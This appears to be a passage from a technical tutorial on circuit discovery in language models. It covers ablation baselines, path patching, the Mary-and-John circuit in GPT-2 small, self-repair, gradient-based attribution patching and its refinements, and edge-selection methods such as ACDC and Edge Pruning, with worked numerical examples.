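On the Mary-and-John task, the damage that Li and Janson measured with the optimal constant was, for the median head or MLP layer, 11.1% of the damage from zeros, 17.7% of the damage from random other inputs and 33.0% of the damage from averages. The optimal constant contains no information about the particular input, so the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing. Most of the importance measured with the older methods was therefore harm done by the replacement value. The order of importance also changed. The ranking from optimal ablation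 had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.825 for averages and 0.590 for zeros.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the unit added nothing? | Later units may depend on its usual output |
| Average | What if the unit added only what is typical of these inputs? | The average may never occur in practice |
| Value on a random other input | What if the unit responded to a different text? | It adds false information |
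| Value on a matched prompt | Does the unit carry the difference between these two prompts? | Someone has to write the pairs |
| Optimal constant | How well could the model do without this unit's information about the input? | It requires training, and the constant is specific to the target inputs |

Optimal ablation gives no importance to a unit that outputs the same thing on every target input, because a constant can replace it perfectly. For example, it would miss a unit that always signals that the next word should be a name, as would a contrast prompt that keeps the grammar. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs implicit.

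### Changing one route at a time

Patching a head changes the input of every later unit. If the output changes, the head may have acted on it directly, through one later head, or through several. *Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes what a sender passes to one chosen receiver and leaves its other routes alone. It takes four runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the values.
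2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the values.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender set to its corrupted value and all other heads held at their clean values. Record the input that the receiver gets.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route that passes through them. In Wang and colleagues' version, routes through MLP layers stay open and count as part of the direct path. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes.

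Patching a single route can distinguish structures that patching whole components cannot. Suppose heads A and B both affect the model's output, and B receives A's output. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B adjusts the strength of A's signal. Patching either head as a whole changes the model's output in both cases, but patching the direct route from A to the model's output changes it only in the second.

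Path patching takes a lot of compute because the researcher has to repeat the test for many pairs of senders and receivers. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) first discard heads that score poorly on a faster measure based on weights and activations, then run path patching on the rest. This removed 56% of the search space on average and made the search 60% to 93% faster on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. On a task about Python documentation, the faster measure alone selected a circuit that performed better than the one from path patching, even though it lacked some of that circuit's heads. This suggests that path patching doesn't give a unique answer.

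### The Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. They began by corrupting the direct route from each head to the logits, using sentences with three unrelated names. This greatly lowered the logit difference for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). At the last word of the prompt, these heads give on average 59% of their attention to the right name, "Mary". To check that the heads copy what they attend to, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three *name mover heads*. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to, which may keep the model from being overconfident.

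Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head's attention is set by comparing a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each earlier one. By corrupting the routes into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they corrupted all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads must therefore carry some signal to avoid "John".

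That signal could identify the name itself or the place where it first occurred. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. The average logit difference, originally 3.55, fell to 2.45 when the altered sentences had unrelated names in the same positions. It fell to −0.99 when they had the same repeated name but the positions of the first two names were swapped, so the model preferred the wrong answer. Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. They then traced the signal further back to heads that detect the repetition.

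| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
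| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the last class, the backup heads, unexpectedly. They ablated the three name movers they knew of to check that they had found them all, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads had made up for the loss, and even head 10.7 switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, while others attend to both names equally or mainly to "John". The choice of which heads to include is somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on a 2% cut-off for the size of the effect.

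When Wang and colleagues set all the heads outside the circuit to their averages, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This score was weak evidence that the circuit was complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, even though the model can use those heads. Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, and a worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

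The circuit did help predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised how often the model preferred "John", the wrong name, from 0.7% to 23.4%. A similar sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

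Li and Janson found that how the manual circuit compares with automatically found ones depends on what replaces the excluded parts. When they used averages, random values or matched-prompt values, automatically found circuits with fewer edges had about 85% less loss than the manual one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They conclude that the manual circuit contains most of the important parts and that spoofing by the excluded ones had hidden this. The fitted constants may also account for some of the circuit's performance, for example by supplying whatever all the prompts have in common.

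### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

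One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top token. Its *total effect* is how much ablating the layer lowers that score. On 1,209 prompts about facts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although it should normally be larger because ablation can also disrupt later layers. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP layers, which usually lower the top token's score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they made up for about 70% of the lost score. Ablating a layer there that adds 2.0 to the score would therefore lower it by only about 0.6.

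In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect by ablating single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied a lot between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

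Part of this apparent repair is a side effect of LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation reduces the divisor enough to scale up the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this accounts for 30% of self-repair. The effect is strongest when the head's output is replaced with zeros, which is another reason to avoid zero ablation.

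Another part comes from later neurons that partly cancel the head's contribution in normal operation. If a head adds 1.0 to the logit and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects and the logit falls by 0.3. That 0.3 is a fair measure of the head's net contribution, so the direct effect of 1.0 is misleading here.

Rushing and Nanda also revised the idea of backup heads. On more general text, these heads sometimes copy names even when nothing has been ablated. They also start copying names in the Mary-and-John task if they receive the input that the name movers normally get. They may be later heads of the same kind that usually don't copy the name because earlier heads already have. This explanation is speculative and incomplete, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such backups.

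In circuit discovery, self-repair mostly makes units look less important than they are. It rarely hides the main ones completely, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and 30% of a large effect is still easy to see. Self-repair is a bigger problem for units near the cut-off, which a researcher may include or exclude depending on how much the rest of the model compensates.

Compensation may also work differently in newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, even without any intervention. When they removed the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer often added something similar to it, though they caution that this may be a separate mechanism. GPT-2 did not show this pattern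 of correction. Much of what researchers know about patching comes from GPT-2 small, so single-layer ablations there may poorly predict how these other models respond.

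## Estimating every component's effect with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every unit and every pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 in Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model. There are far more neurons, especially if each one counts as a separate unit at every token position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching that many units one at a time is impractical, so researchers estimate their effects from gradients.

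### A straight-line estimate

Let M be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let a be the value of one unit. A first-order Taylor expansion assumes that the gradient, ∂M/∂a, stays the same all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one:

M(a_corrupted) ≈ M(a_clean) + (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂M/∂a, with the gradient taken at a_clean.

The last term estimates how much patching would change the metric. Neel Nanda proposed this estimate in 2022 and called it attribution patching.

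A unit's value is usually a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.6, −0.4). The change is (−2, 0.5), so the estimate is −2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −1.4. If the clean logit difference is 3.5, patching this head should lower it to about 2.1.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). A unit's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier units, so patching the edge from u to v changes v's input by exactly the change in u's output. The score is therefore

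score(u → v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of M with respect to v's input).

Suppose the head above feeds one later head, where the gradient at the input is (0.5, −0.2), and also feeds the logits directly, where the gradient is (0.1, −0.2). The two edges score −1.1 and −0.3. These add up to the head's own score of −1.4, because the gradient at a unit's output is the sum of the gradients at all the places that receive that output.

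Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, on the clean and corrupted prompts, give the change in every unit's output. The backward pass, on the clean prompt, gives the metric's gradient at every unit's input, using the gradients of later layers to calculate those of earlier ones. Each edge's score is then the dot product of the output change at the unit where the edge starts and the input gradient at the unit where it ends.

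Syed and colleagues compared EAP with the automated search by Conmy and colleagues, which patches edges one by one. On two of three tasks, EAP was better at recovering the edges that researchers had found by hand, even though its estimates were rough. On a task about Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large as those effects. Rough estimates can still separate the few edges that matter a lot from the thousands that barely matter.

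Recovering a known circuit is also a weak test. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the heads in the manual Mary-and-John circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, meaning it did no better than the model with every edge corrupted.

### When the gradient is zero

The straight-line assumption fails badly when the metric has levelled off at a unit's clean activation. Suppose the metric is M = min(a, 1), where a is the unit's activation. M rises with a until a reaches 1 and is flat after that. Let a be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers M from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But M is flat at a = 3, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching estimates an effect of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, even though the unit is responsible for the whole behaviour.

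The estimate can also be too large. If we start from the corrupted run, where a = 0, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3, but restoring the clean value raises M by only 1.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues developed in 2017 to measure the importance of a network's inputs, averages the gradient at several points between the two values. In the example, the midpoints of three equal steps are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, where the gradients are 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 1/3, by the change of −3 gives −1, the right answer. This works because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change, if the points are close enough together to represent the path.

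Hanna and colleagues combined this with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. They don't move each unit's own value in a straight line, since that would take separate runs for different layers. Instead they blend the two prompts. Since the model works with token vectors, it can process a mixture of "John" and "Sally" even though no such word exists. EAP-IG runs the model on m blends, from mostly corrupted to fully clean, and averages the gradients:

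score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (1/m) × Σ (gradient at v's input on blend k), for k = 1 to m.

The result for min(a, 1) therefore doesn't carry over exactly. All the units' values change together as the prompt changes, and a given unit's value need not change linearly. The number of points also matters. Hanna and colleagues use five blends, at 1/5, 2/5 and so on up to the clean prompt. If a changed linearly with the blend, its values would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and the gradient would be 1 only at the first. The estimate would be −3 × 1/5 = −0.6, which is too small in magnitude but no longer zero.

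Blending also solves a problem with KL divergence. The divergence from the clean model's output is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so the gradient is zero and plain attribution patching scores every unit at zero. On a blended prompt, the output differs from the clean one, so the gradients are usable.

### How much integrated gradients help

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, scoring faithfulness from 0 (every edge corrupted) to 1 (the full model).

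EAP-IG did as well as EAP or better on all six tasks, but the gain varied a lot. It raised faithfulness by about 0.1 at small circuit sizes on completing a year, and by at least 0.2 on naming the country for a given capital. EAP failed worst on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. It had scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, an edge the task requires. On the Mary-and-John task, integrated gradients hardly helped. With the logit difference as the metric, both kinds of circuit levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

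EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the measured effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. Surprisingly, EAP ranked the full list of edges more accurately. EAP-IG was closer to real patching only among roughly the top 50 edges, but those matter most because the rest have little effect.

The intermediate points may matter less than the theory suggests. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients on just the clean and corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG beat this simpler method only on subject-verb agreement. Much of the benefit seems to come from using the corrupted prompt's gradients as well as the clean prompt's. In the min(a, 1) example, averaging the gradients at the two ends, 0 and 1, gives an estimate of −1.5.

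### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for units that attribution patching wrongly ranks as unimportant. They found two common causes of this error. Their method, AtP*, corrects each one separately.

One cause is saturated attention. Softmax turns a head's query-key scores into attention weights. If only one key changes, its weight is w = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score relative to the others. Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 after patching. The weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119, so the head almost stops attending to that token. But the gradient at s = 6 is about 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025, or −0.02, when the real change is −0.88.

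AtP* avoids this by calculating the new attention weights exactly. It then multiplies the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights, so the linear estimate begins after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a unit's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the unit look ten times less important than it is.

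To prevent this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that causes the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1.00, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The final score is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10. This matches the true total only because of the numbers chosen, but the unit no longer ranks near the bottom.

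These corrections matter most for a single prompt pair. On the pair "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country: China", in a 12-billion-parameter model, the attention correction removed most of the serious misses among attention units, and the repeated backward passes found several important neurons that had been missed. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so averaging over many pairs already removes much of its effect and makes the extra backward passes less useful.

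### Changing the rule for going backwards

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with a different multiplier. Relevance patching, the method it introduces, borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining predictions. That technique divides the output score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among its inputs, and so on, using rules designed to keep the total constant.

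For a nonlinear function inside an MLP layer, the multiplier is the ratio of output to input rather than the slope. For min(a, 1) at a = 3, the ratio is 1/3. Patching in a corrupted value of 0 changes a by −3, so the estimated effect is −3 × 1/3 = −1. This takes only one backward pass, but the estimate is exact only because the corrupted value is 0. If it were 2, patching would change nothing, yet the estimate would be (2 − 3) × 1/3 = −0.33.

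| Change in a | True effect on min(a, 1) | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, three midpoints | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0 to 3 | +1 | +3 | +1 | +3 |

Other rules treat LayerNorm's divisor as fixed and halve the credit wherever the model multiplies two values. Without the halving, each factor in 3 × 2 = 6 would receive a credit of 6, for a total of 12. The rules also hold attention weights fixed, so a unit gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, as the S-inhibition heads do in the Mary-and-John circuit.

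Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts in eight models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It agreed with real patching better than attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP layers. The gap was largest for the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Patching an MLP layer's whole output makes a big change, which a straight-line estimate from the clean value is likely to get wrong. On subject-verb agreement in a 70-million-parameter model, with learned features as the units, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients and took less computation.

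Researchers have since used relevance patching in larger models. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to select the MLP neurons that matter for a prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It then groups those neurons with a clustering algorithm and has other language models describe the groups. The paper repeats the analysis in Qwen3 32B.

### A path that avoids flat regions

Integrated gradients can still waste points on regions where the gradient is close to zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, followed one edge on the Mary-and-John task and found almost no gradient over the first and last fifths of the straight path. They propose a path that adapts to the model. It starts from the clean value, and each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted value. EAP-GP then averages the gradients along this path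 and multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's value. On six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, they report gains in faithfulness of up to 17.7% over earlier gradient methods at the same circuit size.

The reasoning behind the method is open to question. Zero gradients in flat regions are accurate, because the metric doesn't change there. In the min(a, 1) example, the two zeros bring the average down to 1/3. If all three points lay on the slope, the average would be 1 and the estimate would be −3. Once the path bends, the total change times the average gradient also isn't guaranteed to equal the real effect. The path also needs a gradient to follow, and there is none at a = 3, so the method couldn't take its first step. Real models have many outputs and their gradients are rarely exactly zero, so EAP-GP may still work well in practice, but experiments would have to show that.

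The experimental results conflict. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares EAP-GP with EAP-IG in two versions of GPT-2 small, one given ordinary further training and one trained to resist small disturbances to its inputs. Each method's score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, with a maximum of about 10.4. On the Mary-and-John task, EAP-IG scored 0.87 and 0.60 in the two models, while EAP-GP scored −0.97 and −0.70. A negative area means that the circuits did worse than a fully corrupted model over much of the range. EAP-IG also scored higher on the year-completion task, and using a selection method that keeps the circuit connected did not change the result.

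This is weak evidence against EAP-GP itself. No public code was available, so Elimadi wrote a version from the published description and simplified it by using one path for all edges instead of one for each unit. Elimadi also says a bug could explain the scores. For now, EAP-IG is the safer choice, since several groups have used it and its code is public.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how seven language models decide how many closing parentheses a line of code needs. They first tried faster approximations to patching, including edge attribution patching, but none produced reasonably faithful circuits. They then switched to real patching, but had enough compute to use it only on attention heads, so they kept all the MLP layers in the circuit. They give no figures for the failed attempt, so it's hard to tell whether better settings would have helped.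 One possible reason for the failure is that the models use many heads and neurons that each promote several answers at once. Finding the circuit then depends on estimating many moderate scores accurately, which is harder than finding a few large ones.

### When to confirm by real patching

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter. A researcher estimates every unit's effect with gradients, then actually patches the units, starting with those with the largest estimated effects. In GPT-2 small, checking the top 500 edges takes 500 runs per prompt pair instead of 32,491. In models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this method found the most important units with less computation than any alternative they tried, such as patching units in groups. It worked only somewhat less well on a pair of unrelated passages than on carefully matched prompts.

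Patching the top-ranked units reveals which ones the gradient overrates, but it misses units that the gradient underrates because they never reach the top of the list. To look for underrated units, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining units. If groups that contain a certain unit change the metric no more than groups that don't, the unit probably has little effect. Testing enough groups gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any missed unit. The limit is valid only if the effects of the units in a group roughly add up, and self-repair and AND or OR structures can prevent this.

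How much to check depends on the claim. A researcher who wants a list of candidates to study may not need any patching. Claiming that one head matters requires measuring that head directly, and claiming that nothing else matters also requires testing the random groups. Units near the cut-off are also worth checking. For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching directly instead of estimating, since there are few layers and the straight-line assumption is least reliable for large changes.

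Syed and colleagues used a similar two-stage approach for edges, removing most of them with EAP and then running the slower automated search on the rest. On the Python documentation task, this recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

Measuring each edge's effect perfectly doesn't guarantee the best circuit. When Hanna and colleagues asked GPT-2 small for a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and neither circuit based on real patching was as faithful at that size. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well by leaving out heads that normally work against the right answer.

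## Selecting the subnetwork

An edge's score measures its effect in the intact model. A circuit leaves out most of the model, so an edge that hardly mattered before may become essential. Choosing a good circuit is therefore harder than ranking the edges, and selection methods differ mainly in how much they account for these changes in importance.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues call their automated search ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It starts with the whole graph and shrinks it:

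1. Sort the units from output to input and take the first.
2. For one edge into that unit, swap in the value from the corrupted prompt and run the remaining graph.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the unit's other incoming edges, then move to the next unit. Stop after the last one.

Working backwards helps because a unit that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output, so its incoming edges are removed too.

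A higher τ gives a smaller circuit, but τ limits the damage from each removal, not the total damage. With τ = 0.001, the search could accept 500 removals that each add 0.0009 and end up with a divergence of 0.45. The stopping rule doesn't check the total, so researchers usually try several thresholds and compare the results.

The search also tests each edge only once, so the circuit it finds can depend on the order of testing when two edges carry the same signal. Suppose edges a and b carry the same signal to a head that needs only one of them, and τ is 0.01. If the search tests a first, it removes a, because the head still receives the signal through b and the divergence doesn't change. Removing b would then cut off the signal and raise the divergence by, say, 0.5, so the search keeps b. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. The two circuits are equally faithful, and neither shows that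 the model had two routes.

Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers before edges from earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. They report one case in which the order changed their results. Repeating the search in other orders can find some of the edges the first search missed, but each repeat takes as much computation as the first.

ACDC also tends to miss heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit. It found them only at very small thresholds when it used KL divergence, and not at all when it used the logit difference, because removing them improves that score. Matching the full model's logit difference instead made the search unstable, because the same edge can look helpful when the circuit's logit difference is below the target and harmful when it is above.

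### Keeping the highest scores

Selecting edges by gradient-based scores takes almost no further computation once the scores are known. Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k. A researcher can also keep every edge that scores above a chosen threshold, or try many values of k and measure the faithfulness of each circuit.

Selecting edges by score handles redundant edges worse than ACDC does. Edges a and b both score about zero, so the method removes both and the circuit loses the signal. Using noising, Chen and colleagues found that one-by-one removal and learned masks keep some of the edges in an OR structure, while linear scores keep none.

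The top k edges also may not form a connected graph. Suppose a head has two incoming edges that score 0.9 and −0.6, and its only outgoing edge scores 0.3, the sum of the two. Keeping edges with an absolute score above 0.5 retains both incoming edges but drops the outgoing one, which leaves them with no path to the output. Conversely, if a head has 100 incoming edges that score 0.01 each and one outgoing edge that scores 1.0, the same cut-off keeps only the outgoing edge. The head then receives only corrupted values and passes on a corrupted result.

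A common remedy is to build the circuit backwards from the logits, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a unit already in the circuit. Every edge then has a route to the output, but the method still relies on scores from the intact model.

### Learning a mask for every edge

A learned mask lets training decide about all the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, freeze the model's weights and give the edge from each unit u to each later unit v an adjustable number z between 0 and 1. The input to v becomes

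sum over u of [z · (u's output) + (1 − z) · (u's corrupted output)].

If u outputs 2.0, its corrupted output is 0.4, and z is 0.75, then v receives 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.6 from u. The edge is fully in the circuit at z = 1 and fully out at z = 0. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the full model's.

Edge Pruning adds a penalty, λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², because every mask could otherwise stay at 1. Here s is the fraction of edges removed so far, and t is a target that rises during training. Training also increases λ₁ and λ₂ while s is below t. A second set of masks, one per unit, can switch off all of a unit's outgoing edges at once. Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty reaching small circuits without these unit masks.

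The number of edges changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Making the masks random during training solves this. Each step draws the mask value z from a distribution that has some chance of giving exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts a parameter, log α, that shifts those chances, and the expected number of edges changes smoothly with it. With the published settings, z is exactly 0 about 3% of the time when log α is 0, 71% of the time when it is −3, and 98% of the time when it is −5.

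After training, each mask value must be rounded to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues choose the rounding threshold so that the share of edges kept equals the average mask value. The threshold is usually between 0.2 and 0.8. An edge that was 60% present in training may end up fully present or absent, so only a test after rounding shows how good the circuit is.

"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) on four tasks in GPT-2 small, using separate prompts for finding and testing the circuits. The differences were small on two easy tasks, Mary-and-John sentences from a single template and the choice between "he" and "she". They were large on year completion and on Mary-and-John sentences from 30 templates. On the 30-template task, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness with less than half as many edges. The table gives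 results for that task with about 3.4% of the model's edges kept, on one H100 processor.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning takes about the same time in both cases because the number of training steps is fixed. The comparison uses plain EAP, without integrated gradients, so it doesn't show how masks compare with the best gradient scores.

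Masks don't solve the problem of redundancy. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training from 12 random starting points on three of the tasks. The circuits were almost equally faithful and almost the same size, but for a typical pair, the shared edges made up only 50% to 70% of all the edges in the two circuits combined. At 60%, two circuits of equal size share three quarters of their edges. The remaining quarter depends on the random start, so a researcher should check any one of those edges across several runs before giving it much weight.

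Training may also find a subnetwork that imitates the behaviour but isn't how the model produces it. Conmy and colleagues tested an older method, which masks units instead of edges, on a control network with reset weights. The method could still partly fit the full network's outputs there, especially when zeros replaced the removed values. The researchers took this as a sign that the method is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

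In the largest test, Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with three worked examples.

| | Edges | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy | Same answer as full model |
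|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82.00% | 90.00% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

The last column is more informative than the accuracies. The instruction circuit's accuracy is less than three points below the model's, but the two give different answers on one prompt in ten, so some of the circuit's errors and successes differ from the model's. The two circuits share 653 edges. These edges alone reach 72.5% accuracy with the instruction, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100s. The circuits were still too large to interpret as a whole, and the researchers could describe only a small region around two heads.

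### Training models to have small circuits

A circuit may be large because the model spreads each computation over many parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this when training small transformers on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few input and output connections.

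They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they learned masks over very small units, including single neurons and single entries of the residual stream. Every mask was exactly 0 or 1 even during training, so the backward pass used the slope of a smooth curve in place of the missing gradient. Training minimised the task error plus a penalty for each unit kept, and removed units were set to their average value over the training data. When sparse and dense models had equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in the dense models, which have almost no zero weights. Ablating only the circuit also badly damaged performance on the task.

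The quote-closing circuit has 12 units and nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would therefore dilute the average and cause the model to choose the wrong number of brackets. Both the circuit and the full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence that the circuit is understood than a small edge count, because it concerns inputs outside the original task.

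Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect such models will never be as efficient as dense ones. Current processors are built for dense blocks of numbers, and even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring that routes each weight separately.

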